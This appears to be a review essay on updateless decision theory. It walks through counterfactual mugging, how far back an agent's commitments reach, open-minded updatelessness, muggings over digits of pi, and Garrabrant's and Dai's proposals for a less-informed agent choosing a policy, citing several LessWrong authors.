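The Prometheus case is a weaker argument for keeping an imaginary commitment than the hitchhiker case. The hitchhiker was already alive and had something to lose if the driver left. A person whom Prometheus rejects never exists, so taking one box makes sense only for someone who values having existed. HonoreDB acknowledges that some people don't, and another commenter suggested that total utilitarians should take one box and average utilitarians should take both. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes such choices as cooperating with one's past self, but the person choosing the boxes had no past self before Prometheus chose.

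Someone who might be a simulation run by Prometheus also has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, since that choice could cause Prometheus to create the real person.

HonoreDB then replaced Prometheus with natural selection, which favours people disposed to have many children. This seems to imply that anyone who takes one box should also try to have as many descendants as possible, even by immoral means. HonoreDB found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

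Several readers pointed out that evolution doesn't predict anyone's decisions. A person exists because their ancestors reproduced, and deciding not to have children can't show that those ancestors failed to. HonoreDB suggested that a correlation might be enough, as it would be if Omega filled the box based on what the most similar past player had done. A reader replied that people who exist already know their parents had children. The correlation is also weak, because a modern person's reasons for having few children are unlike anything most of their ancestors considered.

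These replies don't cover parents who had good grounds for predicting how their child would turn out, and who would not have had the child if they had predicted something different. The man in Schwarz's example, who is deciding whether to have children, is in a similar position because his father's reasoning matches his own. Both cases are closer to Prometheus than to evolution, and an updateless agent would have to take them seriously.

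### How early an agent's influence can begin

Soares proposes, as a first approximation, that a person who exists in several places or at several times can control what comes after each of those occurrences, but nothing before the earliest.

He then qualifies this, because a person's decision procedure is much smaller than the person and exists in many more places. If a predictor reasons accurately about what the procedure will choose, Soares counts that reasoning as another instance of the procedure. The procedure can therefore control what the predictor does next, even if the person hasn't yet been born. Soares says that his decision procedure controls the future of each of its instances, not that he personally controls the past.

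The distinction between person and procedure is clearest when a choice depends on personal detail. A predictor may easily work out that Soares will take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it would need a copy of his whole mind to predict what he would draw if someone handed him a pen. Soares adds that people who are still undecided about Newcomb's problem use much more of their minds to decide, so the distinction matters less for them. Carlsmith found this coherent but suspected that any remaining disagreement would be about which words to use.

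Soares's account makes Drescher's case less strange. A snapshot of particles from a billion years ago isn't an instance of anyone's decision procedure, so nobody controls what it contains. When Omega uses the snapshot to work out what a person will choose, Omega's reasoning is an instance of that person's procedure, and Omega fills the box afterwards. Similarly, Prometheus's choice would depend on the person's procedure if he reasoned through what that person would do, but not if he had only noticed that people with a certain ear shape tend to take one box.

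The account doesn't settle whether the agent should pay if the coin was tossed a thousand years ago. The agent's procedure had no influence on the toss, but it can influence the prediction that Omega would have rewarded if the coin had landed heads. Whether the agent should still give heads any weight is a separate question about its probabilities.

### One mugging from several moments

The candidate moments can disagree about a single game. Suppose the coin fell tails a thousand years ago, and a machine's history goes as follows:

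- January: a designer who has read the chronicle, and so knows the result, chooses how the machine will make decisions.
- February: the designer switches the machine on, without telling it the result.
- March: Omega scans the machine.
- April: the machine first becomes able to plan.
- May: the machine reads the chronicle.
- June: Omega explains the game and asks for $100.

The table shows what paying is worth from each moment. The causal column counts Omega's prediction only if Omega makes it after that moment. The other column treats the prediction as depending on the policy, no matter when Omega makes it.

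| Cut-off | Chance of heads | Causal effects only | Prediction depends on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier moment: June, once Omega has asked | 0 | refuse (−$100) | refuse (−$100) |
| Just before the machine learns of the game, in June | 0 | refuse (−$100) | refuse (−$100) |
| First ability to plan, in April | 1/2 | refuse (−$50) | pay (+$4,950) |
| Activation, in February | 1/2 | pay (+$4,950) | pay (+$4,950) |
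| The designer's choice, in January | 0 | refuse (−$100) | refuse (−$100) |
| No date: a prior that gives heads an even chance | 1/2 | does not apply | pay (+$4,950) |

Fisher's critical point could go in several of these rows. April is a natural time for the machine's dispositions to form, but February comes before the scan. In Newcomb's problem, he puts the critical point before the first event in the usual description. If Omega began its story with the toss, the same rule would put the critical point a thousand years ago.

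Judging from an earlier moment doesn't always favour paying. The machine pays if it judges from February but refuses if it judges from January, because the designer had learned something from the chronicle that the machine didn't know. A designer who hadn't read the chronicle would have wanted the machine to pay.

### Dates and states of information

The earlier date determines what the agent could still have affected. It also determines which probabilities to use, but only if someone existed then whose beliefs the agent can adopt. A billion years ago, nobody had beliefs about Omega's coin. Nesov stipulated that the coin was deterministic. If the whole universe is too, tails was already certain a billion years ago, so an agent that used the objective chances from that time instead would give heads zero probability and refuse to pay.

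Heads is an even chance for an agent that doesn't know the result, whether or not the coin has been tossed. An agent could therefore judge its policy from a state of information instead of a date. For Omega's game, it could use probabilities based on the rules but not the result. It could then pay whether the coin fell yesterday or a thousand years ago, and whether or not it read the chronicle at school.

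The state of information from which a policy is judged need not be one that anybody was ever in. The newer of the company's two machines started with Monday's news already in its prior. It could still set the news aside, judge the policy as the older machine does, and pay. But it could not describe this as keeping a commitment it would have made earlier, because it had always known about the toss.

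## What the imagined earlier self is taken to know

An agent that sets aside the result of Omega's coin toss must decide what else to set aside. Its real first self may have known almost nothing and believed some very odd things. If the agent imagines that self knowing everything the agent knows now, the imagined self knows that the coin fell tails and refuses to pay. If the agent imagines that self with only its original beliefs, the agent has to act on whatever mistakes it started with.

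### The cost of a poor prior

Demski, in *In defense of open minded UDT*, imagines an agent whose prior gives some weight to Lizard World, where lizards disapprove of updateless reasoning and richly reward anyone who would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Suppose that weight is 1%, the reward is $1,000,000, and the agent expects one mugging if it is on Earth.

| Policy | Earth (99%) | Lizard World (1%) | Value by the prior |
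|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $0 | $4,900.50 |
| Refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The agent refuses to pay Omega, even if it has lived on Earth for years and knows there are no lizards. It could lose more if the lizards had different preferences. If they gave $1,000,000 to anyone who would burn $5,000 on Earth, the policy of burning the money would have an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $5,000 = $5,050, so the agent would burn $5,000 even though it knows the lizards don't exist.

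Programmers can't avoid this just by leaving strange possibilities out of the prior, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world its makers didn't foresee. Demski points out that people who say an updateless agent pays Omega assume that nothing else in its prior gives it a reason to refuse. Whoever describes the game supplies a sensible prior, but a real agent has to get its prior some other way.

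Even an agent with a sensible prior can lose a lot of money by acting on it. In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. By the original prior, every payment is as good a deal as the first, so a fully updateless agent pays $5,200 a year for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would eventually feel foolish.

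He considers a compromise called Eventual Learning. The agent follows the policy that looks best from a point in its past, and that point moves forward with time, so the agent eventually takes every observation into account. An agent that always judges by what it knew ten weeks ago pays Omega for the first ten weeks, $1,000 in total, and then stops. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every time, because ten weeks earlier it didn't know how that week's coin would fall. It also stops trying to please lizards ten weeks after it rules them out.

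An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning is unstable. By its original prior, it gives up an expected $4,950 for every week it refuses to pay, so at the start it would want to rewrite itself to keep paying. Demski imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent passes up money on Earth only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it ignore that reason. He replies that the reason comes from the prior, so it is only as good as the prior. He uses Eventual Learning to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, but doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

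The critic also says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski answers that someone can trust beliefs they don't yet hold. Alice may expect Bob's beliefs to be more accurate than hers because he has seen more, even if she doesn't know what they are. Similarly, an agent's first self could defer to its later self about whether lizards exist. Demski gives the example of a machine that is supposed to act on human beings' prior. Its builders have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic, they want the machine to find out which is right and update. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they ought to use.

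This would let the agent correct its first self about lizards while still ignoring how Omega's coin fell. But the agent needs a rule for distinguishing corrections to its prior from ordinary new information, and Demski doesn't claim to have one. He mentions that Garrabrant and another researcher suggested the possibilities in a prior might bargain. A bargain might give little to a possibility like Lizard World, which demands a lot from all the others. However, the self that pays Omega gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to agree unless the payment is part of a larger deal.

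### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

The earlier self may also have failed to think of some possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what a committed agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed its commitment. They worry about artificial agents that commit hastily, before thinking of everything that matters.

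The example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor foresees Alice's plan perfectly and makes the best reply to it. He drives straight if she would swerve on seeing him do so, and swerves if she would drive straight anyway. A "crazy" predictor drives straight whatever she plans. The table shows what Alice gets.

| Alice's plan if the predictor drives straight | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
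|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | he swerves: 0 | they crash: −10 |
| Swerve | he drives straight: −1 | −1 |

If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, driving straight is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so swerving is better when p is above 0.1. Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she commits to driving straight. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy.

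If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new possibility, keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she works out the prior she should have started with if she had known about crazy predictors, and switches to the plan that is best under that prior. For instance, if she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, driving straight is worth −5, so she swerves.

Open-minded Alice is still updateless. She adds a possibility to her prior without using what she has just seen to judge how likely it is. Suppose she decides that p should have been 5%. Driving straight is then worth −0.5, so she keeps going. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy and they will crash.

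Closed-mindedness has the advantage of consistency over time, since the agent never abandons its plan. But Macé and colleagues consider closed-mindedness clearly undesirable if the prior left out something important. It can also leave the agent with no plan, for example if the agent discovers a rule that makes the planned move impossible.

An open-minded agent gives up that consistency, and other agents can take advantage of this. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he drives straight to make her think of them. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the plan that is best by its revised prior. They describe a cautious variant that returns to its old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but in this game this variant crashes into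 crazy predictors. They prefer the agent that is sometimes exploited.

They also allow that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded, so open-mindedness isn't guaranteed to be stable either. The agent might do this to save computation, or because it expects later reflection to give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. It might also do this because other agents can predict a fixed plan more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

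Much depends on how the agent revises its prior. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, an agent that discovers a new possibility should preserve the relative probabilities of those it already knew about. The rule doesn't specify how much probability to give the new one, which is the only number that matters to Alice. Some philosophers also reject the rule because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. An agent might also revise its prior after thinking about how to set priors in general, as one of the proposal's originators explained in a comment on *In defense of open minded UDT*. If it realised that it should never have taken lizards seriously, it could dismiss them this way.

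Kokotajlo, who described agents racing to commit, found the idea of a reconstructed prior "fishy". In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, he objected that agents could still race to influence one another's priors. One agent could commit to an outlandish threat, knowing that the other, on becoming aware of it, would revise its prior in a way that favored giving in. A defender of the proposal replied that an agent aware of such threats from the start would also have given in, so an agent that becomes aware of them later is no worse off. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make threats. Kokotajlo granted that ignoring ordinary evidence might reduce the problem without solving it.

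Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, says that open-minded updatelessness "probably doesn't end up working", but gives no argument for this. Soto thinks open-mindedness helps an agent decide which partial commitments look good, but that the agent must still choose between responding to what it learns and holding firm. He adds that researchers still disagree about whether the approach can do more.

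### Muggings over mathematical facts

Some facts follow from what an agent already knows but take effort to work out. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces Omega's coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to think either result more likely, so paying looks as good a policy as it does with a coin.

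The digit is even, and the agent may calculate this before it has to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument that it should still pay. Suppose an AI that can't yet calculate the digit is writing a successor that can. It has to decide whether the successor will pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi would accept this bet, so it would write a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

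This seems to mean that an agent should permanently keep the probabilities it once gave to mathematical statements. But a successor that can easily calculate the digit of pi may find paying as absurd as paying because 2 + 2 = 4. A reader of Nesov's post asked whether he would still pay if Omega replaced the digit with the ten-thousandth positive integer, or simply with the number 0.

The argument about the successor shows only that an AI that doesn't yet know the digit should commit to paying. An agent that has already calculated the digit and still wants to pay has to imagine an earlier self that was worse at arithmetic.

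One participant in the discussion thought this was unnecessary. On that view, an agent can wait, calculate the digit and refuse if it is even. If the digit is odd, Omega's simulation of the agent will find this and agree to pay, so the agent gets $10,000. Nesov answered that Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even, not what it would do after finding an odd digit, and that this agent would refuse in that case.

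Nesov's answer requires Omega to reason about an impossible situation. If the digit is odd, no agent that calculates correctly can find that it is even. One proposal is for Omega to go by the shorter proof of what the agent would do. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Omega could prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". But for an agent written to pay on an even digit, the first proof only requires reading its code, while the second is longer because it requires calculating the millionth digit of pi to show that the assumption is false.

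This also suggests a reply to the reader who proposed using the number 0. The method works only if the mathematical fact is harder to establish than the facts about the agent's code. Showing that 0 is even takes no long calculation, and any agent able to make a bet would always have been sure of it. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from a similar idea, that an agent too "stupid" to calculate the result should agree to pay. An agent that can now calculate the result still has to decide how much arithmetic its imagined earlier self could do.

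Negotiators can face the same choice. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai considers parties building a shared AI who must decide how much weight it will give to each party's goals. They can set the weights now, while unsure of mathematical facts that affect what each party stands to gain, or have the AI set them after it has worked those facts out. Dai also asks whether they should bargain as if they knew less than they do.

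### A small agent choosing for a larger one

Garrabrant proposed a way to limit what the earlier self knows. An agent can't choose a policy without calculating, but it can limit the calculations that go into the choice. A version of the agent with very little computing power chooses a program, and the full agent runs it. The weaker version uses whatever it can work out itself. It treats the results of harder calculations as observations the full agent will make later, and decides in advance how the full agent should respond to them.

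Suppose calculating the millionth digit of pi takes ten seconds. If the small agent has one second, it gives the digit a 50% chance of being odd and chooses a program that pays. If it has twenty seconds, it can calculate that the digit is even and choose a program that refuses to pay. If the problem instead depends on whether 0 is even, any small agent knows the answer, so the full agent never pays.

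Garrabrant noticed that a CDT agent has the same relation to Son-of-CDT. In each case, an agent that knows less decides how a more capable one will act. He concluded that any agent that can rewrite itself, and whose computing power grows, becomes updateless about the calculations it couldn't yet do when it rewrote itself. He had found "son of" agents unsatisfying to think about because predicting one requires first working out what the original agent would turn itself into. His proposal doesn't specify which decision theory the small agent uses, so there is a version for CDT and another for EDT.

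If Garrabrant is right, the contrast between full and forward-only updatelessness is less sharp for the results of calculations than for coin flips. An agent has to do some calculation to have probabilities at all, so its prior can come before all of its observations but not before all of its calculations. Even a fully updateless agent therefore has to judge its policies by the probabilities it has at some stage of its reasoning.

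As Nesov objected, the identification doesn't recover deals that an agent missed before it rewrote itself. To pay on Wednesday after hearing the result of Monday's coin toss, the agent would have to give the choice to a small agent that hadn't heard the result.

Dai had made a similar proposal in 2011, and he saw a difficulty in deciding how much computing time the small agent should get. With too little, its probabilities may be so rough that it makes a terrible choice. With too much, it may work out facts that weaken its bargaining position. Suppose it has to choose a demand in the earlier game of dividing $100 with a rival:

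| Time to think | What the small agent concludes | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| One second | the rival will probably give way | demand $90 |
| One minute | the rival probably won't give way to $90 but will accept half | demand $50 |
| One hour | the rival has bound itself to demand $90 | accept $10 |

If the rival is equally stubborn, the agent that thinks for a second gets nothing. The one that thinks for an hour gets $10. Thinking for a minute may be best, but the agent can't know this without doing some of the thinking it wants to limit. Dai expected rival builders to each give their machine's small agent too little time to think, so that it would commit before the others and avoid learning what they had committed to.

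Garrabrant had no solution to this. He planned to leave the amount of thinking adjustable and try to prove that, when it is set high enough, the agent does well on problems that are hard enough. He said this might show what a solution would achieve but wouldn't supply one.

### Using information without being exploited through it

Soto believes that no rule for choosing the setting will suit every agent. An agent that might one day face a mugging over a digit of pi has a reason not to let its behaviour depend on that digit. But it also has reasons to use it, since knowing more usually helps an agent get what it wants. Soto argues that the same conflict arises for every piece of information. An agent that responds to what others do can avoid conflict with them, but they can exploit its responses. In chicken, a driver who always swerves for an aggressive opponent avoids crashes but encourages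 opponents to be aggressive.

An agent can avoid the conflict if it knows exactly when it will need the information. For example, if the agent will need the digit only if a quiz show host asks for it, the agent can commit to calculating the digit for the host, forgetting it afterwards, and acting everywhere else as if it had never known the digit. Soto argues that agents usually can't foresee all the uses of a piece of information. An agent also can't learn everything first and decide later what to ignore, because what it has learned will influence that decision.

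Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, except when another agent punishes it just for having learned something. He thought the punisher would have to act against its own interests.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and admitted that he had caricatured such agents as scared of information. He said the conflict is over whether the agent's acts should depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this using its prior, so agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate. He knew of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would end up with priors that prevent such failures.

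Soto's answer seems correct, because Yudkowsky's reply doesn't give the agent a good prior. The agent that burned $5,000 for the lizards was not afraid to learn that it was on Earth. It learned this and acted exactly as its first self would have wished.

Another commenter proposed that agents should update on calculations but not on observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and they would still pay Omega when the coin fell tails. They would refuse to pay in muggings over digits of pi once they had calculated the digit, but the commenter was willing to accept this because such muggings are probably rare. Soto doubted that calculations and observations can be sharply separated. He also thought that bargaining could often resemble a mugging over a mathematical fact, since agents can work out one another's strategies just by thinking. Rivals that commit before doing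 their calculations could exploit an agent that always acts on its own.

### Setting aside evidence about one's own values

An agent also learns from experience what it cares about, and whether others care about the same things. This matters for evidential cooperation in large worlds, a proposal about cooperation with distant agents. If the universe contains many agents that reason alike, one agent's decision to help others get what they want is evidence that the others are deciding to help too. Each may therefore do better by promoting a mixture of everyone's values, giving more weight to the more common ones.

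Schmied thought this kind of cooperation required the right view of how decisions are connected, but not updatelessness. A reader replied that updatelessness could make a great difference, because people's beliefs about which values are common come largely from observation, including observation of themselves. Someone who set all these observations aside might have no particular reason to think their own values were common, and might give more weight to other values.

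Suppose distant agents have one of two sets of values, A or B, and every proportion of A to B is equally likely by the prior. An agent that finds it has A treats itself as a sample of one, and its estimate of the proportion with A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It can produce either 3 units of what A-agents want or 5 units of what B-agents want, and it weights each by how common it thinks the values are:

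| | Produce for A | Produce for B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting itself as evidence | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67 |
| Setting that evidence aside | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 |

The agent promotes A if it uses what it knows about itself, and otherwise promotes B, which it doesn't value at all. It may also have to set aside evidence that agents who reason as it does tend to share its values. Without that evidence, it has less reason to expect the agents who follow its example to produce anything it wants.

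The case resembles Omega's game, with the agent's values in place of the coin. Before the agent knew whether it would have values A or B, a policy of producing for B would have looked better. Now that it knows it has A, the policy helps only agents with values it might have had. An agent that won't pay Omega to benefit a self that saw heads has at least as much reason to refuse here, because the self that saw heads would have wanted the same things it does.

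An agent could set aside evidence about the world but keep its present utilities, as in one version of Meacham's theory. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an open-minded agent should revise its values as well as its prior.
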